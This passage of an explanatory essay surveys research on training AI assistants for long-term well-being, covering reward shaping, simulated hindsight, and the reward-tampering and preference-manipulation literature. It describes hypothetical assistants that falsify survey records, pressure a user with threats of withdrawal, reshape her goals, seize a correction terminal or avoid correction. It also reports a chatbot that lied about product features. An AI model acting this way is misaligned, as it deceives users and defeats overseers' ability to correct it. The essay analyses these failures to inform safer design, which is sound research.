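If suggestions about board games are associated with the same gains as advice about a marriage, the content of the advice probably didn't cause the gains. People who act on suggestions may be more ready to change their lives, or may want to give the researchers good news. In the holiday example, a hidden common cause also made a harmless activity look beneficial.

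Rewarding a model when people follow its advice would also be a poor choice, because it could again train the model to flatter. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow the model's advice when it flattered them.

The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either conversation was better than none. It also tested one short conversation, mostly about everyday problems, with a filter that blocked potentially harmful replies. Months of use, or use in a crisis, could have different effects.

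*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 992 people who discussed relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One version of the model had no information about the user, another received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third received a profile drawn from a survey. In all three groups, people rated the model as more useful and competent each day and felt closer to it. Personalisation didn't speed this up, and people were at first less inclined to take advice from the personalised versions.

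Satisfaction ratings can rise over time even when a model isn't getting better at helping people. Usefulness ratings rose by about 0.14 points a day, and about as fast for the version without memory. People were getting used to the model, which had not become more helpful. After five days, people who had used the version with or without memory were also less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice. These results concern attitudes and behaviour, not well-being. Because everyone used a chatbot, some of the changes could also come from answering the same questions every day.

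### Cheap signals about later outcomes

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) discusses several ways to train on something other than immediate approval, and orders them by cost. The cheapest is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's point of view, or offering support without endorsing everything the user believes.

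One example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's mixed romantic signals. Answering "They're probably just busy" is harmless once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the user from facing the truth, even though no single reply looks bad. A marker for helping people tolerate uncertainty would favour a different answer even on the first day.

Cheng and colleagues found some experimental support for one of these markers, since sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. But if developers reward such mentions, a model may learn to add a stock sentence about the other person's feelings while still endorsing the user. Developers would need to keep checking that the marker predicts real outcomes.

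Asking raters a different question takes even less work. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026), people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, compared replies to posts about self-discipline. They ranked language models' replies above the most popular human comments, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. So the wording of the question affects what a model learns, though the raters were still guessing about the future.

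A more expensive option is a value model, which uses an unfinished conversation to predict how things will turn out. Developers survey some users later and train the model on their answers. It can then score every turn of other conversations. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) applies a similar idea to a dialogue system's written instructions. Feedback on a whole conversation gives only one verdict for many turns, so the method also gives feedback on each turn, combining signs of the user's mood with estimates of long-term success.

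*Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests using what people do next as the later outcome, rather than relying on survey answers, because a user may thank an assistant and then buy nothing, or buy something and return it a week later. It also advises trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. Someone can run code at once to see if it works, but has to wait weeks to learn whether advice about leaving a job was good.

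### Predicted welfare as the reward or as a hint

Training can use a value model's predictions in two ways, and the difference matters when the predictions are wrong. In the opening section's example, a user asks about leaving a job. The user's welfare four weeks later is 5.8 after a reassuring reply and 6.4 after a challenging one. Suppose the value model instead predicts 6.5 after the reassuring reply and 6.3 after the challenging one.

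If the developer uses these predictions as the reward, the assistant learns to reassure people. The value model's error is now part of the objective, so further training only makes the assistant reassure them more reliably.

The developer could instead keep the survey answer at week four as the reward, and use the predictions to hand out some of the credit early. This is potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. The prediction at a given state s of the conversation is called its potential, Φ(s). Whenever the state changes from s to s′, the system receives an extra reward of

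F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. The potential is zero once the survey is over. With γ = 1 and a prediction of 6.0 before the reply, the rewards are:

| | Reassuring reply | Challenging reply |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the reply: new prediction minus old | 6.5 − 6.0 = +0.5 | 6.3 − 6.0 = +0.3 |
| At week four: survey answer minus last prediction | 5.8 − 6.5 = −0.7 | 6.4 − 6.3 = +0.1 |
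| Total | −0.2 | +0.4 |

The totals differ by 0.6, as the survey answers do, so the challenging reply gets the higher total even though the prediction favoured the other one. In a longer conversation, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only the starting potential remains, and no reply can change it, so the best policy stays the same. Shaping would also have prevented the problem with the AI therapist that earned credit for each one-minute abstention, because a patient who stayed at the same stage would bring it no further credit.

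This guarantee applies to the best policy, which a system may never reach. A bad value model can still slow training, especially when there are few survey answers. Missing answers are a bigger danger. If a user never replies and the developer leaves the early reward in place, the reassuring reply still gets +0.5 and the challenging one only +0.3. The developer would have to cancel the early rewards from such conversations, and would still learn only from people who answer surveys. Anderson and colleagues also point out that shaping helps assign credit but doesn't specify the right objective.

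### Simulated hindsight

Developers can also show raters what is likely to happen before asking for a rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that an immediate rating is partly a prediction. A shopper who gives a chatbot five stars is partly predicting that the television it recommended will suit her, and the chatbot can make that prediction more favorable by exaggerating. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that people judge an unfinished course of action by imagining how it will end.

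Liang and colleagues have a language model simulate the user's decision and its result, which the rater sees before giving a rating. The model can simulate the result without seeing the chatbot's claims. The chatbot's exaggeration may still persuade the simulated user to buy the television, but it won't affect how well the television works in the simulation.

The researchers tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. In the shopping task, the chatbot knew the features of three products, and a customer played by another language model had to ask about them. That second model also simulated the results. The customer's true utility was −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who spent $500 when $400 would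 have been enough scored 0.8.

When the researchers trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose and true utility fell until it was negative. In one case, the resulting model claimed that two products had the required 8K screen when none of the three did. With simulated hindsight, both measures rose. The researchers then had 200 people use the two kinds of chatbot, each with an assigned shopping requirement:

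| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would see no reason to prefer the second chatbot. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not significantly for the other one. Training on immediate ratings seems to have removed most of the information they contained about true utility.

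It is much easier to simulate hindsight about buying a television than about a life decision such as leaving a job. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a simple fact, but a simulation of leaving a job has to cover weeks of searching, money worries and family arguments. Liang and colleagues stress that the chatbot has no incentive to distort a simulation it can't influence. However, errors in the simulation will still affect what the chatbot learns. If the simulator wrongly assumes that people who resign soon find better work, the chatbot will learn to recommend resigning.

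### Comparing what actually happened

Another option is to compare whole courses of events, for example by preferring conversations that people regret less a month later. The developer then doesn't have to decide which message did the good or rely on a simulator. However, this option takes the most time and data, because the developer has to wait for real outcomes and needs a great many of them.

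In the job example, the challenging reply leaves people 0.6 points better off on average. Suppose survey answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who got the challenging reply will report higher welfare only about 58 per cent of the time. The other 42 per cent of comparisons would favor the other reply, so the model would need thousands of comparisons to learn which reply is better. Real outcomes are therefore more useful for checking a signal that is easier to collect than for replacing it.

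### Engagement and surveyed value in recommender systems

Developers of recommender systems face the same choice on a larger scale. A video platform automatically records every user's clicks and watch time, but it has to ask people whether the time was well spent.

Suppose viewers watch one video for 12 minutes on average, and 30 per cent of them say the next day that it was worth watching. They watch another for 6 minutes on average, and 70 per cent say so. The first video ranks higher by watch time and the second by survey response. A platform might compromise by multiplying the two measures, which gives the first video a score of 3.6 and the second 4.2. But if people watched the first video for 15 minutes instead of 12, it would score 4.5 and rank higher, even if the share who thought it worth watching stayed at 30 per cent. Any weight on watch time rewards the system for prolonging viewing.

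Surveys reach only a few viewers, so the platform has to predict everyone else's answers from their behaviour, and these predictions carry the same risk of overoptimisation as any reward model. Advertising researchers have worked on a related problem, since many purchases happen long after a click. *DMRL* (2026) predicts long-term results from people's early responses to a change, and separates patterns that hold for everyone from those specific to one group. The platform chooses which result to predict, so it could use the technique for next year's advertising revenue as easily as for how users judge the time they spent.

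### An opt-in mode for well-being

Anderson and colleagues accept immediate approval as a reasonable objective for coding or summarising. For help with personal problems, they want providers to offer at least one widely accessible mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. Users would choose this mode themselves and could also choose the assistant's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them when it matters. When the assistant disagrees, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it. Providers would have to state what each mode optimises. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives another reason to offer choices: no single default can suit 500 million weekly users.

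One objection is that people will find such an assistant intrusive and stop using it. Anderson and colleagues reply that the ordinary mode would remain available. But if people have to choose the coaching mode, some who need it may never do so. When Kumar and colleagues surveyed 148 undergraduates, many said they would rather discuss a personal problem with a friend-like or standard chatbot than with a coach. Opt-in use also makes the mode harder to evaluate, because people who ask for a coach may already be more ready to change. To address this, a provider could give the mode to a random half of those who request it and compare the two halves later.

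Critics also doubt that anyone can measure long-term well-being reliably enough to train on it, and fear that trying would lead to surveillance. Anderson and colleagues answer that companies already optimise for engagement, which affects people's lives without anyone auditing the results. They propose voluntary follow-ups that collect as little as possible. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues suggests that follow-ups are feasible, at least when participants are paid. Privacy is the harder problem, partly because Anderson and colleagues also want a well-being mode that would detect repeated reassurance-seeking, disrupted sleep and growing dependence on the assistant. To do this, it would have to keep track of some of the most sensitive things people tell the assistant.

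The paternalism objection is that a well-being mode imposes the provider's idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues answer that users can choose the mode, see its reasons and switch it off, but they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. Consent answers much of the objection, as it does when someone hires a personal trainer, but it doesn't settle what the mode should aim for. Someone may want help to stay in a difficult marriage for the children's sake, even if leaving would raise their life satisfaction. A mode trained only on satisfaction scores would push that person towards leaving. The provider could let users set the goal, but the mode would then sometimes help them pursue one that is bad for them.

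A provider might get the same benefits as training on later outcomes by telling an ordinary model to be more candid. Anderson and colleagues expect such instructions to conflict with what the model has learned from approval. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, instructions about safety and concrete steps made no difference to well-being, but the trial didn't include instructions to act as a candid coach. A provider could test the idea directly by randomly assigning volunteers to either an ordinary model with coaching instructions or a model trained on later outcomes, then surveying both groups a few months later.

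## When the system can change the measurement or the person

A provider that surveys people after months of coaching is questioning people its own system has had months to influence. Suppose an assistant's reward is the life-satisfaction score, from 0 to 10, that a user called Nadia gives at the end of each month. The assistant can earn more by helping her. It can also raise the score in three ways that need not improve her life:

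- It alters the record. With access to the survey database, it changes her 5 to a 9.
- It alters how she reports. Just before the survey arrives, it mentions that low scores could get it withdrawn. Nadia is fond of it, so she answers 8 although she feels no better.
- It alters what she wants or feels. She had hoped to leave a dull job. Over several months the assistant talks her out of that hope, and she now gives her unchanged life an honest 8.

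Theories of welfare disagree about whether Nadia is better off for having abandoned her hope. If she really does feel better, a hedonist has to count that as a gain, just as a hedonist has to count lasting bliss from electrodes. A desire theorist who goes by what she used to want would not count it as a gain.

Systems that maximise a count of goods can also falsify records. An assistant told to raise Nadia's savings could forge a bank statement, but an auditor could check the statement with the bank, and flattering Nadia wouldn't change her balance. Under a welfare objective, Nadia is part of the measuring instrument, because the developer learns how her life is going mainly from her answers, which depend on her own standards. The developer can't isolate her from the assistant, as an electricity company can lock its meter in a box, because the assistant is supposed to improve her life.

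### Paths from action to reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A diagram for Nadia's assistant would contain these paths:

- action → Nadia's life → her answer → reward
- action → stored answer → reward
- action → how she fills in the survey → her answer → reward
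- action → what she wants → her answer → reward

A system can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path from one of its actions to the reward. Lying on such a path doesn't guarantee that the system has that reason. The developer wants to keep the path through Nadia's life and remove the others.

Everitt and colleagues use the term reward tampering for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. A system can tamper with the scoring rule, with the feedback that trains the rule, or with the information the rule receives. In one example, a robot is meant to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its scoring rule wrongly rewards rocks. The user corrects the rule if the robot walks past, but the robot can also change the rule by stepping on switches. The best plan for an ordinary reinforcement learner is to set the switches so that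 rocks and diamonds both earn reward, then collect everything. In another version, the robot can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera.

One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to evaluate every plan by the current scoring rule, so that changing the rule for later would not raise a plan's score. But a robot that takes its own future behaviour into account may protect a faulty rule from correction. For example, if the rule rewards gathering rocks and the user wants diamonds, the robot avoids the user and gathers rocks, because it would stop gathering them once corrected. A robot that plans as though its current rule would govern all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

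Hibbard suggested in 2012 that designers deal with false information by basing the reward on the system's beliefs instead of its raw observations. A robot that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens can still work out that no diamond is there. An assistant rewarded for its own best estimate of Nadia's welfare would gain nothing by coaching her answer, because it would know that it had coached her. This works only if the scoring rule is based on a correct interpretation of the system's beliefs and the system observes enough to tell how she is doing.

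These arguments assume that the scoring rule affects the world only through the system's actions. That is reasonable when the rule is a file on a server, but it fails when the rule is Nadia's values, because they also determine what she does. If the assistant serves the values she has today, and she wants above all to save for a house, it would still have a reason to weaken her interest in seeing friends, because she would then spend less.

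In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) imagines owners who want a system to maximise human happiness and begin by rewarding it for the number of smiling people. When it exploits a loophole, they use a terminal to send a better rule that excludes people on smile-inducing drugs. An ordinary planner would have a strong reason to seize the terminal and enter a rule that gave it an astronomical reward. Even a 1 per cent chance of winning could make a fight for the terminal worthwhile.

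Holtman's alternative plans its actions for an imaginary world where later signals from the terminal don't affect the reward, then performs the same actions in the real one. This removes the direct reason to seize the terminal, but the system might still dismantle it for scrap metal. Similarly, a system with no incentive to change a person's answers could still put her at risk if it had some other use for her time or money.

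### Learning a goal without choosing it

A system that learns its objective while pursuing it can also raise its score by influencing what it learns. If Nadia describes more modest goals on a Friday evening than on a Monday morning, an assistant that chooses when to ask her partly determines which goals it has to meet.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study this problem through a child who asks one parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 to a child with that goal. Becoming a doctor is harder and brings a reward of 1 to a child with that goal. Whether the child can manipulate the process depends on what the parents would say:

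| Parents' answers | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |
| A separate coin toss decides each answer | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| One coin toss decides both answers | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |

A learning process is unriggable if the system's behaviour cannot change the reward function it expects to end up with. Formally, the average

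Σₕ P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R

must be the same for every policy π, and must remain so from any later point in the process. Here h is a complete history of what the system did and observed, and R is a possible reward function. In the first row of the table, the child can rig the result by choosing whom to ask. In the other two rows, the average is halfway between the two careers whichever parent the child asks.

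An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. The world must already determine the right reward function, or at least its probabilities, so that learning is only a matter of finding out which world one is in:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where μ is a possible world. When one coin toss decides both answers, either parent reveals the same fact. With separate tosses, the mother may say banker while the father says doctor, and the child's goal then depends on whom the child asked. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is not always true.

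A chess example shows why the stricter condition matters. A coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black, and the program gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if its opponent wins instead. White and black are still each the rewarded side half the time, so the process is unriggable. Yet the program should swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

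Rigging can lead to plans that are worse by every standard under consideration. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right, a child who knows how each parent will answer will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process would produce this kind of loss under some reassignment of its reward functions.

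### What the system would have learned otherwise

Their solution uses a counterfactual. If you tell a system to maximise the reward function someone put in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence what they wrote. If you tell it to maximise the one someone will put there in an hour, it can write that function itself. But if the target is what someone would have written had you never switched the system on, writing its own function doesn't change the target.

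To apply this to any learning process, the designers fix a default policy π₀ and use the reward function the process would have produced under it:

P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h)

The child's default could be to ask the mother. The right career is then the one she would have named, even if the child asks the father or nobody.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with money on one side of a robot and a stethoscope on the other. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The table shows the true reward of the best behaviour each type of learner found, assuming the mother's answer is correct.

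| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| A separate coin toss decides each answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| One coin toss decides both answers | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because its goal would be formally set only once it heard her. When both parents would say doctor, it asked neither and went for the money, because leaving the goal formally undecided let it count half the banker's reward. An assistant with the same flaw would avoid asking Nadia about her ambitions if it expected her answer to make its task harder.

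The drawback of this construction is that the system must know what it would have learned had it acted otherwise. That was easy in the grid world, where the mother's answer did not depend on anything the robot did. For Nadia, the system would have to know what she would want after a year without an assistant, and she will never live that year. This is the same problem as estimating W(b), but with her values in place of her welfare. Everitt and colleagues think a system could learn to make such estimates if the same stable causes operated in the actual and counterfactual worlds, though this could take a lot of computation.

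Even a perfect estimate could serve Nadia badly. If the assistant tells her about a nursing course and she comes to love the work, it will go on serving the goals she would have had if she had never heard of the course. An uninfluenceable process also doesn't stop a system from pressing people for information, and Everitt and colleagues mention forceful interrogation as a possible result. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The designers would therefore have to settle much in advance, including what counts as asking.

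### Which self should judge

The work discussed so far treats the right goal as something to discover or protect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers people whose values actually change, partly because of the system. In its model, a person has a different reward function in each state of mind, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. Developers then have to decide which of these reward functions to use to evaluate the system's actions.

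In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. The assistant could also soothe her worries until she was content with her diet. Suppose the present Alice and the Alice she could become would rate three policies like this, with invented numbers:

| What the assistant does | Alice now | Alice later | Sum |
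|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps pressing her to eat well | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Leaves her diet alone | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Soothes her worries about fast food | 1 | 9 | 10 |

If the earlier Alice is the judge, the assistant keeps pressing her, even if her health has recovered and she has good reasons to change her mind. If the later Alice is the judge, it soothes her worries, which would horrify the earlier Alice. If the two ratings are added, it still soothes her worries, because the enthusiasm it created outweighs her original objection.

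Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious way to count both. The system may follow a policy only if every self the person could become would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. In Alice's case, this rules out both pressing and soothing, so she gets none of the help she asked for.

A system that judges outcomes by a person's earlier values may still change those values. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant still judges by his original ambition and encourages him to continue.

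Recommender systems usually score each moment by the person's reaction at that moment. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. His first exposure scores −100 because he doesn't want to see them, but it also turns him into a believer, so each later exposure scores +100. From the third exposure onwards, the total is positive, so the system gains by converting him. They also prove a more general result for a simplified model with two states of mind, where the change from one to the other cannot be reversed. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change.

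This complicates training on later outcomes. A longer horizon exposes influence that backfires, such as clickbait that loses people's trust after they click. But it also gives slow persuasion time to work. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes the incentive to influence people.

We also can't tell from the numbers which influence is acceptable. If we replace Bob's conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the numbers stay the same, but many parents would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including one based on a person's idealised preferences, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing. They see no way to avoid judging which changes are legitimate.

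### Ignoring effects that run through preferences

Developers may be able to postpone that judgement by withholding credit for changing people's preferences. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by manipulating it. Their example is a person's political beliefs. A path-specific objective scores an action while holding the delicate part as it would have been under a default action:

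score(a) = U(a, Z under the default action)

Here U is the usual total reward and Z is the delicate part. Suppose a news service can recommend either a single topic or a varied selection to a reader. The single topic brings 3 extra clicks because she already likes it, and 5 more because it narrows her tastes and makes them easier to predict. The varied selection brings 4 extra clicks and doesn't change her tastes. Ordinary training counts all the clicks, so the single topic scores higher, 8 to 4. A path-specific objective leaves out the 5 clicks gained by narrowing her tastes, so the varied selection scores higher, 4 to 3.

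In a toy test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and gets a reward of 10. When the objective holds the person's position fixed, pushing earns nothing, so the agent takes the long route and gets a reward of 1. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short route, and the objective gives it no reason to pull them out.

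Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method in a simulated recommender system. It slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that side effects nobody is aiming for are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand competing pressures, but say that stability is hard to prove.

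The calculation also needs an estimate of how preferences would have developed under the default action. Developers can make this estimate by simulating a trusted policy, extrapolating from how tastes usually change, or assuming tastes will stay as they are today. Beyond a single step, no experiment can determine these effects without further assumptions, because we can't observe someone who receives a month of recommendations while her tastes develop as if she hadn't received them.

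The delicate part is hard to define for welfare because much of what helps people works by changing them. If it includes everything in Nadia's mind, a therapist program gets no credit for easing her depression, and a hedonist's objective has nothing left to reward. The developer could withhold credit only for changes in her ambitions and standards, and reward relief from pain. But therapy often relieves pain by lowering impossible standards, so someone still has to decide which changes should count.

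### What has happened and what has been tested

Trained systems already influence the people who rate them. Carroll and colleagues cite sycophantic language models and clickbait in recommender systems as documented examples, and the misleading shopping chatbot in the previous section is another. This doesn't require a deliberate plan to deceive, because raters make mistakes, and a system that learns to predict those mistakes scores higher than an honest one.

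Targeting the scorer can be just as simple. Through trial and error, the ordinary learner in the grid world settled on never asking the question whose answer would have corrected it, because it scored better that way.

Few of the remedies have gone beyond theory or small simulations:

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Learning what a default policy would have taught | Worked in a grid world where the default answer was easy to predict |
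| Path-specific objectives | Worked in a toy task, and slowed preference drift in a simulated recommender |
| Planning with the current scoring rule, or scoring beliefs | Argued from causal diagrams |
| Planning as if later reward signals had no effect | Mathematical design |
| Acting only if no possible self would object | Mathematical analysis of invented cases |

Almost none of this evidence comes from real users. People tried simulated hindsight, but only for shopping, where the chatbot had little opportunity to change what they wanted.

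Developers can make the cruder kinds of influence harder by storing survey answers where the system can't access them and using the independent, unpredictably timed surveys suggested earlier. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely as systems become more capable. These precautions also don't help if an assistant changes what Nadia hopes for, because her answers would be sincere. The developer could ask her at the start which changes in herself she would welcome, and compare her later answers with that. But the comparison can't show whether she has since changed her mind for good reasons.
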